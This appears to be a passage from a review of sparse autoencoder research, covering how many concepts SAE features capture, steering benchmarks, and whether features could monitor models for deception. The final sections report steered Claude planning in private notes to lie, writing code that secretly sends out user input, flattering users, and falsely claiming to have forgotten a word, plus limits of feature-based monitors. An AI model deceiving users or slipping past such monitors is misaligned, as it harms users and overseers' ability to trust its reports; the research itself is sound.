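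The researchers also tested four features they had chosen for being straightforward, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well each feature's description fitted about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active. The description nearly always fitted when the feature was strongly active, but the fit was worse when it was weakly active. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

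These ratings show whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Testing whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present is harder, because it requires a fair set of examples of the concept. Anthropic's researchers tried this in the July update by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 short passages for each of the four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The other three features did not fully match the loose names the researchers had given them, and there was some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic. A feature called "brain sciences" may therefore cover only part of what a reader would expect from the name.

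The number of concepts could be well below the number of features. In one sense it could also be higher, because a combination of features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE with no feature for New York City could still represent it by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State.

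### Which concepts got a feature

The paper's most informative evidence on coverage is a completeness test, in which the researchers started from a list of concepts and looked for matching features. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a Feynman feature, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely qualified.

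Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE.

They then tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. What mattered was how often the word appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common elements almost always had a feature and rare ones usually did not, and larger SAEs reached rarer concepts. The cutoff also followed a simple rule across all three SAEs. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature at a frequency slightly below

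1 ÷ (number of live features)

With 1 million live features, this is a little less than one appearance per million tokens, and with 12 million, a little less than one per 12 million. Templeton and colleagues suggest Zipf's law as a possible reason. It is the observation that the nth most common item in a collection is often about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE learns concepts roughly in order of frequency, it would then have to grow tenfold to reach concepts ten times rarer.

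The test has some weaknesses. The researchers measured frequency by searching for the word itself, so uses of "lead" the verb counted toward "lead" the metal. The SAEs' training text was also very similar to the model's, so it is unclear whether a concept lacks a feature because it was rare in the SAE's training text or in the model's. And a concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of features, as with New York City. But the same pattern appeared in four unrelated categories and in SAEs of three sizes, so it is probably a fair guide to what these SAEs learn.

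The rule also implies that a full map would take far more compute. Finding a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion live features, 85 times as many as the largest SAE had. Training compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the data must also grow 85-fold, and compute rises by a factor of about 7,200 (85 × 85). This estimate is for one layer and assumes that the method gets no more efficient.

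Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains, but thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of finding them all. They said that finding every feature in every layer would take an untenable amount of compute, and suggested looking for SAEs that need less compute or less data.

Anthropic acknowledged near the end of the May post that its features were "a small subset of all the concepts learned by the model", and that the computation for a full set "would vastly exceed" what it had used to train the model. Earlier in the post, it called the result "a rough conceptual map" of the model's states halfway through its computation. The full post is accurate, but "millions of concepts" comes first and sounds like most of them, and readers can't tell from the number alone that the total may be in the billions.

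In the July essay, Olah illustrated the shortfall with San Francisco. The 13 million features included some of the city's neighborhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such things, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Olah called these rare features a possible "dark matter" of neural networks, after the matter that astronomers can detect only by its influence, and thought the rarest might remain impossible to find without a large gain in efficiency.

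The figure of a billion features is inferred from what the model knows, on the assumption that each piece of knowledge has its own feature. If a model represents a coffee shop by combining features for its street, its neighborhood and coffee, far fewer features would be enough. The figure is better taken as an illustration of how far 13 million might fall short than as an estimate.

### OpenAI's 16 million features

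OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) was more guarded. OpenAI described its result as 16 million "oft-interpretable patterns" and said at the start that people don't currently know how to make sense of the activity inside language models.

Gao and colleagues had trained the SAE on 40 billion tokens, at a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Only 7% of its features were dead, which left about 15 million live ones, more than in Anthropic's largest SAE, which was twice the size. Two changes accounted for most of the improvement. The team initialized each feature's encoder vector to match its decoder direction, and they added a loss term that trained dead features to predict what the live ones had missed, so that dead features could come back into use. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in the team's experiments, so good engineering could largely fix the problem.

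The SAE still lost a good deal of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, the model predicted about as poorly as one trained with 10% of the computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the deletion-based measure they had criticized, which would imply almost no loss. The comparison with training can also mislead, because language models improve slowly with more computing power, so a modest loss in prediction corresponds to a large cut in computing. It is still more useful than the deletion-based score because it compares the damaged model with a working one.

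Gao and colleagues also reported that a large fraction of the randomly chosen activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough. They warned that a description can seem right because it is too broad. Earlier OpenAI work had found a neuron that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation covering every use of "stop" scored highly. This problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, perhaps too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

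OpenAI thought that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need "billions or trillions of features". However, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their own GPT-4 results implies that even this would leave a gap. It predicts the share of variance that an SAE fails to explain from its number of features n and the number k that are active on each token. With k set to 32, it simplifies to about

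unexplained share = 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

The second term shrinks as the SAE grows, but the first does not:

| Features | Predicted unexplained variance, 32 active per token |
|---|---|
| 16 million | 30% |
| 1 billion | 25% |
| 1 trillion | 22% |
| No limit | 20% |

The last three rows go far beyond anything that OpenAI trained, so their exact numbers are not very reliable. But Gao and colleagues were surprised to find that including such a constant term made their formulas fit substantially better. They suggested that activations may contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, plain noise. Allowing more active features lowers the constant only slowly, to about 18% at k = 128. Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same accuracy, and adding features to the SAEs helped less for these models.

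### Gemma Scope covered more layers with smaller SAEs

Anthropic and OpenAI had each studied a single layer of a model that outsiders could not examine. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope was meant to let other researchers do this kind of work themselves. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and on three layers of the 27B version. In each layer of the two smaller models, they trained SAEs on the attention heads' output, the neurons' output and the residual stream. Most of the SAEs had between 16,000 and 131,000 features, though a few had a million.

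Gemma Scope contained more than 30 million features in total, summed over separate SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues noted that many of these features probably overlap, and they did not present the total as a count of concepts. The work took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of storage (roughly 20 million gigabytes), which helps to explain why few groups outside the large companies had tried it. Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025 and covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

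Since the SAEs were public and came in many sizes, outsiders could also study what they leave out.

### The part that larger SAEs may never explain

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) borrowed Olah's phrase "dark matter" but used it for everything in the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Rare features that the SAE has not learned are one possible cause of this error, and a larger SAE should reduce that part. The remaining question is whether the error has other causes.

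Engels and colleagues took the error on each token, x − x̂, and measured how much of it a linear function of the activation x could predict. If an SAE lacks a feature for some concept, its error contains that concept's direction, in the amount that was present. When the direction barely overlaps with the others, a linear function can recover this amount from x almost exactly. Missing features should therefore show up mostly in the predictable part of the error, which they call linear error, rather than in the rest, which they call nonlinear error.

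The test used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Depending on the SAE, a linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the error. Larger SAEs had less linear error, as one would expect if they had learned features the smaller ones lacked. But in the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAE size increased from 16,000 features to a million, as long as the number of active features was about the same. In the other layers it seemed to fall somewhat, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

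Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features scored about 5 points lower on an automated interpretability test. These gaps are in the expected direction but not large, so the split between missing features and something else probably isn't clean. The nonlinear error also wasn't harmless noise, because leaving it out damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

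Engels and colleagues tested whether a weak encoder caused the error by keeping the SAE's directions and replacing its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of them. The total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Using SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model worked better, predicting 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. They concluded that there is still room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger".

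If they are right, some of what the 2024 maps missed consists of rare features, which a large enough budget could in principle capture. The rest is a kind of structure that this type of SAE doesn't capture at any size tested so far.

Even the features that an SAE does learn may cover fewer concepts than their number suggests. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers concepts that vary continuously, which a model might represent as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. If the concept forms a circle, for example, an SAE can cover it with four features that each cover a quarter, or with 24 that each cover a small arc. Using 24 lowers the training loss slightly, and if the concept is common enough, this can reduce the total loss more than learning a rare concept would.

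How bad this gets depends on two numbers. Suppose that the ith most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a concept with n features is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, the number of different concepts that an SAE with N features discovers grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, an SAE with ten times as many features would represent only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, where only the most common concept was continuous, an SAE with 100 million features represented 3 million concepts and used nearly all its remaining features for the continuous one.

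Michaud and colleagues could not say whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a language model's concepts. They did find a reason for optimism when they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points varied in strength as well as position, which may be more realistic. Extra features soon stopped helping these SAEs, so dividing the same concept further brought no benefit.

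## The claim that features could control a model's behaviour

Even an incomplete set of features would be valuable if each one could be used to control the model's behaviour. In May 2024, Anthropic reported that turning a single feature of Claude 3 Sonnet up or down changed the model's answers to match. The company hoped that this technique, called steering, would help make models safer and less biased. It demonstrated steering publicly with a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

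### How steering works

Researchers steer a model while it is running. Templeton and colleagues did this at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and repeated these steps for every token in both the user's question and the model's answer:

1. Encode the activations x to get the strength of every feature, and decode them to get the reconstruction x̂.
2. Keep the error x − x̂.
3. Fix ("clamp") the strength of one feature at a chosen value c, such as ten times the highest strength it reached on the SAE's training data, and leave the other features alone.
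4. Decode again with the new strength, add the error back, and let the model continue from the result.

The error has to go back in because leaving it out would damage the model whatever the feature did. Adding it back also makes everything cancel except the change to the one feature:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength before clamping, and dᵢ is its direction. On most text the Golden Gate Bridge feature is off, so fᵢ is zero, and clamping the feature to ten times its maximum M adds 10Mdᵢ to the activations. Steering with an SAE feature therefore pushes the activations along one direction, and there are ways to find a direction that take less compute. For example, researchers can average the activations on texts about a concept and subtract the average on other texts.

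Feature directions overlap, so steering might have side effects. If another direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the bridge direction, adding 10M along the bridge direction also moves the activations by M along the other one.

Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp a feature outside its natural range to get an interesting result. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation. The model typically broke down at around 100 times the maximum, for example by repeating one token forever. They suspected that a feature normally works together with several related ones, so a single feature has to be exaggerated to have the same effect.

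### Golden Gate Claude

When Anthropic set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Later the same week, Anthropic put a model steered with this feature online for 24 hours, and the public could talk to it by clicking a bridge icon on the Claude website.

According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the post announcing the demonstration, the model would suggest spending $10 on the bridge toll and would write a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison, who called it "absurdly fun and weird", asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". A request for chocolate-covered pretzels produced a recipe with a box of bridge bricks, a gallon of seawater and a trip across the bridge by hot-air balloon or helicopter. Users saw a notice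 not to expect "reasonable" responses.

Anthropic wrote that being able to find and alter such features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. It distinguished steering from merely prompting the model to play a part, and from fine-tuning, which trains the model further and creates "a new black box". It called steering "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That fairly describes the change to the activations, which altered only one direction, but not the effect on the answers, as the pretzel recipe shows.

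### Causal effect and precise control

A feature has a causal effect if changing it changes the model's output in a way that fits what the feature seems to represent. Precise control also requires that changing the feature produce the intended result on most prompts without affecting much else. Golden Gate Claude is good evidence of a causal effect, but it is closer to a counterexample to precise control.

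In its main May post, Anthropic wrote that steering showed that features "causally shape the model's behavior", and concluded that they were probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world. "Scaling Monosemanticity" has better evidence for this than the Golden Gate Bridge example. One feature was active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues turned it up on correct code, the model reported an error that didn't exist. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Both results are hard to explain unless the model uses this feature to represent something like "this code contains an error". But because the researchers used such large values, the experiments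 don't show how much the feature matters in ordinary use.

Anthropic's claims about control were more tentative. The post said that it "might be possible" to steer models towards desirable outcomes, with debiasing as the example. The paper called steering "remarkably effective" at changing outputs in specific, interpretable ways, but its related-work section explained that the aim was to establish causal effects rather than to steer well. It also said, "We haven't rigorously evaluated our features against other steering methods". This lack of comparison was also the basis for AI safety researcher Stephen Casper's complaint that the work had not beaten any baseline.

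An appendix compared steering with features to steering with differences in average activations. It covered seven cases in which a feature had already worked for steering and had been found using only one or two examples with the concept and one or two without it. The team subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a direction, then tuned its strength by hand. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, this direction worked about as well as the feature. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature produced a useful change.

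The features did clearly better in this comparison, but they were bound to, because the team had only picked cases in which they worked. The alternative method also calculated each direction from just two to four pieces of text, and such a direction will pick up a lot that has nothing to do with the concept. Templeton and colleagues called the comparison qualitative and acknowledged that, with more examples, other methods might do as well as features or better.

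### Anthropic's test on social bias

In October, Anthropic tested the use it had suggested in May. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political views, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. It measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, and with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. To check whether steering made the model less capable, it used MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research.

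Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the knowledge scores, and this range was the same for all 29 features. Outside it, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable. If the scale is the same as in the May paper, the Golden Gate example, at 10, was well outside this range.

Within the safe range, steering some features had the effects their names suggested. Turning a feature for anti-abortion views up from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Turning a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" up to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% with no loss of accuracy on BBQ, although the overall bias score fell by about 3%. These results support the hope that steering could reduce bias.

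Other effects were much harder to predict from a feature's label. A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, perhaps because it made the model overemphasize gender. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, though it doesn't particularly respond to text about age. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

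Anthropic called the results mixed and concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes". Its researchers noted that they had identified the features by the text that activates them, which does not guarantee a matching effect on what the model writes. In a limited experiment on the abortion and immigration questions, they also found that prompting the model was about as effective and specific as steering it.

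Steering with features also reduced general performance in a smaller model. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) used features to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse requests more readily. The steered model also refused more harmless requests and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

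In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) provided the rigorous comparison that was missing in May 2024. It tested several ways of making Gemma 2 2B and 9B include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. The 500 concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so each had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

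score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so an answer that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the question gets nothing. By this standard most of what made Golden Gate Claude funny would count as failure. The averages over both models were:

| Method | What it does | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model in words to include the concept | 0.894 |
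| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single direction for the concept | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the direction of the matching feature | 0.165 |

The SAE's average score of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the steered answers scored zero, since the lowest possible score above zero is 1. Stronger steering didn't help, because the model then followed its instructions less well.

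A developer who wants to change a model's behavior can always write a prompt, so a new method has to offer something that prompting doesn't, even though prompting benefits from companies training these models to follow instructions. DiffMean, the closest comparison for the quality of the direction itself, also did better than SAEs, though it needs labelled examples and an SAE doesn't. Templeton and colleagues had expected features to be useful mainly for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. *AxBench* doesn't test this, because it starts with a list of concepts.

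### Recreating the demonstration on an open model

*AxBench* was hard to reconcile with Golden Gate Claude, which had obviously changed its answers and could still hold a conversation of sorts. In November 2025, a Paris-based researcher who publishes as dlouapre tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude using the open model Llama 3.1 8B and a feature for the Eiffel Tower.

The useful range was very narrow and depended on the prompt, and no single strength worked for both "Who are you?" and a request for business ideas. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the user asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 gave a sensible answer that mentioned the tower.

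The steering strength that worked best overall was about twice the feature's natural maximum, far below the tenfold setting in Anthropic's paper. It is unclear why such a high setting worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. On 400 test instructions, graded much as in *AxBench*, the steered model scored 0.44 and an unsteered model with a one-paragraph prompt scored 1.67. Clamping the feature, as Anthropic had done, worked better than adding a constant amount. Discouraging repetition also improved the answers, but prompting still scored higher.

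dlouapre also steered eight Eiffel Tower features at once, spread over four layers, and this was only marginally better than using one. If Templeton and colleagues were right that single features need exaggerating because their usual companions are missing, one would expect a larger gain. The eight may simply have been redundant, however, and the best combination of strengths was hard to find because the scores were so noisy. This was also a single concept in a small model, so it says little about how well steering works in general.

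### Choosing features by what they do

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) replied that *AxBench* had used the wrong features. Some features mainly detect something in the text the model reads, while others mainly affect what it writes. A name based on the text that activates a feature is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output.

In Gemma 2, for example, a feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Turning it up did nothing useful, and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted the word "hair", and at the right strength it led the model to continue a sentence by describing the messy hair of a girl in a crowd. Features that mainly affected the output were more common in later layers, and few features were good at both responding to the input and affecting the output.

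To find the useful ones, Arad and colleagues first listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction should promote, by passing it through the part of the model that turns activations into predicted words. They then strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether those tokens really became likely. This takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled data. Keeping only features with a high enough score improved the *AxBench* results on Gemma 2 9B:

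| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as *AxBench* reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, best selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe selection as a two- to threefold improvement over the scores in *AxBench*. But when they repeated the test without selection, they got much higher scores than *AxBench* had, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the automated judge was unstable. Compared with their own scores, selection multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

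The selected features also cover fewer concepts. The score in the table is an average over only the features that passed, whereas prompting and LoRA were scored on the full list. In a sample from all layers, even a threshold ten times looser removed about 60% of the features. If the feature for a concept fails the test, users will need another method for that concept. The reply shows that *AxBench* underestimated what a well-chosen feature can do, but well-chosen features were still only about half as good as a prompt.

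### The 2026 comparisons

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that many features in *AxBench* had the wrong labels. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active much more often in posts with that tag than in others. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, steering then did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still not as well as prompting.

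Unlike Arad and colleagues, they found that testing a feature's effect on the output added only a little, and that an accurate label based on when the feature was active was nearly enough. How best to choose features is therefore still unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that the features most strongly correlated with a behavior are often not the best ones for producing it. Jørgensen and Hansen see steering as a good way to check what a feature means, but less useful in products, because it always does "controlled damage" to the model.

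The benefit of steering also depends on how good the prompt is. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, reanalyzed an experiment in which Gemma 2 2B classified short texts as positive or negative. Amplifying a sentiment circuit (a set of connected features) raised the F1 score from 45 to 82 with the worst of four prompts, but only from 86 to 89 with the best. Changing the prompt therefore helped more than steering, though doing both worked best.

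In one recent test, steering did beat a prompt. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, November 2026) had models ask a question about a given topic and tried to control which of seven kinds it was, such as a question about causes, evidence or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, steering produced the intended kind more reliably than a prompt did for five of the seven, with almost no loss of fluency. The steering result was the best of 34 combinations of settings, which tilts the comparison somewhat in its favour. As in the earlier studies, steering too strongly made the text worse.

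Morise's method is also very different from strengthening a single feature with a familiar name. On Gemma, it combined 100 features, chosen by a formula that compares how often each is active in different sets of text, and it didn't require knowing what any of them meant. It also needed between 10,000 and 16,000 example texts for each kind of question, so it lost the main advantage of SAE features over other steering methods, which was that they needed no labelled examples.

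## The claim that features could reveal deception and other dangers

Anthropic also hoped to use features to monitor a model without changing its output, by watching which ones became active as it worked. If a feature for deception became active during an answer, an overseer might catch a lie that wasn't evident from the answer. For AI safety, this was the most important promise of the May 2024 work, because a model that deceives people well enough would pass any test based only on its answers.

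### What Anthropic hoped for

In its May post, Anthropic suggested that people might use the new techniques to monitor AI systems for dangerous behavior, "such as deceiving the user", or to remove certain dangerous subject matter from a model entirely. It added that the techniques "can provide a kind of 'test set for safety'". A test set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of training and use to check the finished model. Anthropic's idea was that features could expose problems that remain after training has removed all the bad behavior visible from outside. Chris Olah also linked the results to safety in a thread that month.

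The paper also uses the phrase "test set for safety", but Templeton and colleagues called it "one hope for interpretability" and said researchers would need to know that their analysis still holds in situations unlike the ones they had studied. The company's post left out this condition, though it is the hardest part. A safety test is most valuable for catching a model that behaves well only under familiar conditions.

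Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for businesses, said the company could "picture" using interpretability to warn about models that were being deceptive or considering dangerous outputs. For firms facing regulation, it said the techniques promised "an audit trail for how a model came to produce a specific output". It also said that the research was at an early stage and that a lot remained to be done before it was practical.

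The audit trail is the boldest of these promises, and SAEs alone could not provide it. A list of active features shows which concepts were present at one layer, but not how the model got from the question to the answer. Anthropic made this point in its May post, noting that researchers still had to find the circuits in which the features take part. The company's circuit tracing work in 2025 came closer, but it gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan would need a much higher rate.

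### What the features responded to

Templeton and colleagues found safety-relevant features by searching for them. They gave the model prompts about a topic and looked for features that were active on all of them, often discarding any that were also active on contrasting prompts. In some cases they had Claude write the prompts, for example by asking for examples of AIs pretending to be good. They then turned up some of the features to see what the model would do:

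| Feature | Text or images that activate it | Effect of turning it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities; people bypassing security measures | The model wrote code with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw |
| Backdoors | Discussions of backdoors; hidden cameras | The model wrote a program that secretly sent out the user's input |
| Sycophantic praise | Lines such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable" | The model lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
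| Secrecy | Covert operations, discreet donations | The model planned, in its private notes, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | Fraudulent requests for money | The model wrote a scam email, which it normally refuses to do |

Other features had more alarming names, including "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength" and "self-improving AI". The text that activates them is mostly ordinary. The strongest examples for "treacherous turns" include a company that changes its product after a takeover and a prosecutor who might go back on a deal. Those for "biding time" include characters in dialogue waiting for revenge. A model trained on a lot of human writing would need concepts like these to follow a plot, even if it never betrayed anyone itself.

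The paper's closest example of detecting a lie was a small case study. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which this kind of model can't do while the word is still in the conversation. Claude said it had forgotten. Just before this answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set that feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. Turning up a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

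This is an interesting result about steering, but it is weak evidence that the feature could work as a lie detector. The researchers already knew the answer was false, and they found the feature by looking at what was active on that one prompt. A detector also has to stay inactive when the model is telling the truth, which the case study doesn't test. The examples that activate the feature most strongly are about people torn between two choices, and a model could easily represent such a conflict while giving honest advice about a difficult decision.

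### Knowing about lies

Templeton and colleagues clearly stated most of these limits. They warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They thought the features' existence was unsurprising, since the model had surely read many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots. They were more interested in when the features become active. They wrote that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful.

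"Scaling Monosemanticity" gave an example of how a feature can mislead. When people asked Claude about itself, the active features included ones for destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. The model might use a feature for harmful AI to explain that it has been trained to be harmless, and a feature for emotions might be active when it tells someone that it has none, so these features aren't necessarily evidence of hidden motives. A monitor that flagged either feature would also flag good answers.

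Steering results need similar care in interpretation. When Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it. They found this unnerving, but pointed out that it doesn't mean the model would say such things in normal use, since they had forced it to do something that its training strongly discouraged. The company's post gave a milder warning that the sycophancy feature shows Claude could flatter people, but doesn't mean that it will.

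The SAEs' training text also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, which is the setting where a monitor would work. The features still activated appropriately in such conversations, and even on images, which the researchers took as an encouraging sign. But a few appropriate activations don't establish how often a feature will miss what it is supposed to detect, which is the main concern for a safety monitor.

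### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, the AI safety researcher who complained that the work had not beaten any baseline, had said in advance what would count as progress. On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the paper appeared, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper and gave each a probability. Casper expected the first three because earlier interpretability papers had done similar things. The other seven would have been new, and most required SAEs to compete with existing methods.

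In Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), written on the day of the release, Casper graded the paper. A prediction with probability p earned 1 − p points if the paper did it and lost p points if it didn't:

| What the paper might do | Probability | Done? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people check whether the text that activates a feature makes sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Pick interpretable features and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
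| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Show that running a model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Find and fix a harmful behavior that was in the SAE's training data, as well as other methods can | 25% | No | −0.25 |
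| Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detect abnormal inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Make arbitrary edits to a model, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 |

The total is

0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.74

Casper concluded that the paper was "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but had fallen short of expectations. He counted the experiments on safety-relevant features as a demonstration of a useful type of task, but not as finding and fixing a harmful behavior, because nothing showed that the approach could compete with other methods.

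The score sounds worse than it is. It equals the number of things the paper did minus the sum of Casper's probabilities, or 3 − 3.74, so the paper did about three-quarters of an item less than Casper expected. If the ten outcomes were independent, those probabilities implied about a 25% chance that only the first three would happen, which made this the most likely single result. One more success would have made the score positive. The list is more informative than the total because it shows that the paper had plenty of evidence that features exist and do something, but almost none that they do a job better than the alternatives.

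### The charge of safety washing

Casper's more serious complaint was that Anthropic said it did this research for safety, but kept publishing selected examples and had not tested its tools against other methods on practical tasks. Casper was "beginning to be concerned" that "safety washing" explained this approach better than practical safety work did. The term is modeled on greenwashing and means using safety research to improve a company's image. Casper pointed to the promotional posts that followed each paper and argued that they had led people outside the field to believe that interpretability was solved or soon would be.

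Several commenters thought this was unfair. One blamed other people for claims that the problem was solved, pointing out that Anthropic's researchers had openly said the field had many challenges left. Casper accepted that the researchers had been good about listing the remaining work, but replied that one still has to ask where the misconception came from. Another commenter argued that learning whether the method works on a large model was valuable in itself. Independent researchers could run many of the missing comparisons, but only a company like Anthropic could run the experiment on scale.

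That is a reasonable defense of the division of labor, and Casper's post doesn't show what Anthropic's motives were. The complaint about evidence is much stronger than the one about motives. One commenter who liked the work less suggested an obvious test that was missing: checking whether turning down the sycophancy features improved the model's results on existing sycophancy benchmarks. When asked if the steering examples were already practical, Casper replied that a proper test would start with a list of edits chosen beforehand and compare SAEs with other methods of making them.

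The same commenter found a problem for monitoring. They looked at the feature for AI as a threat to humanity and hoped that text would become gradually less relevant as the feature's activation weakened. Instead, some of the text that activated it most weakly was plainly about the topic, such as a line about machines programmed to destroy all technology except their own. The commenter picked this example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. If it is common, a monitor with a high threshold would miss real cases, and one that reacts to any activation would probably raise many false alarms.

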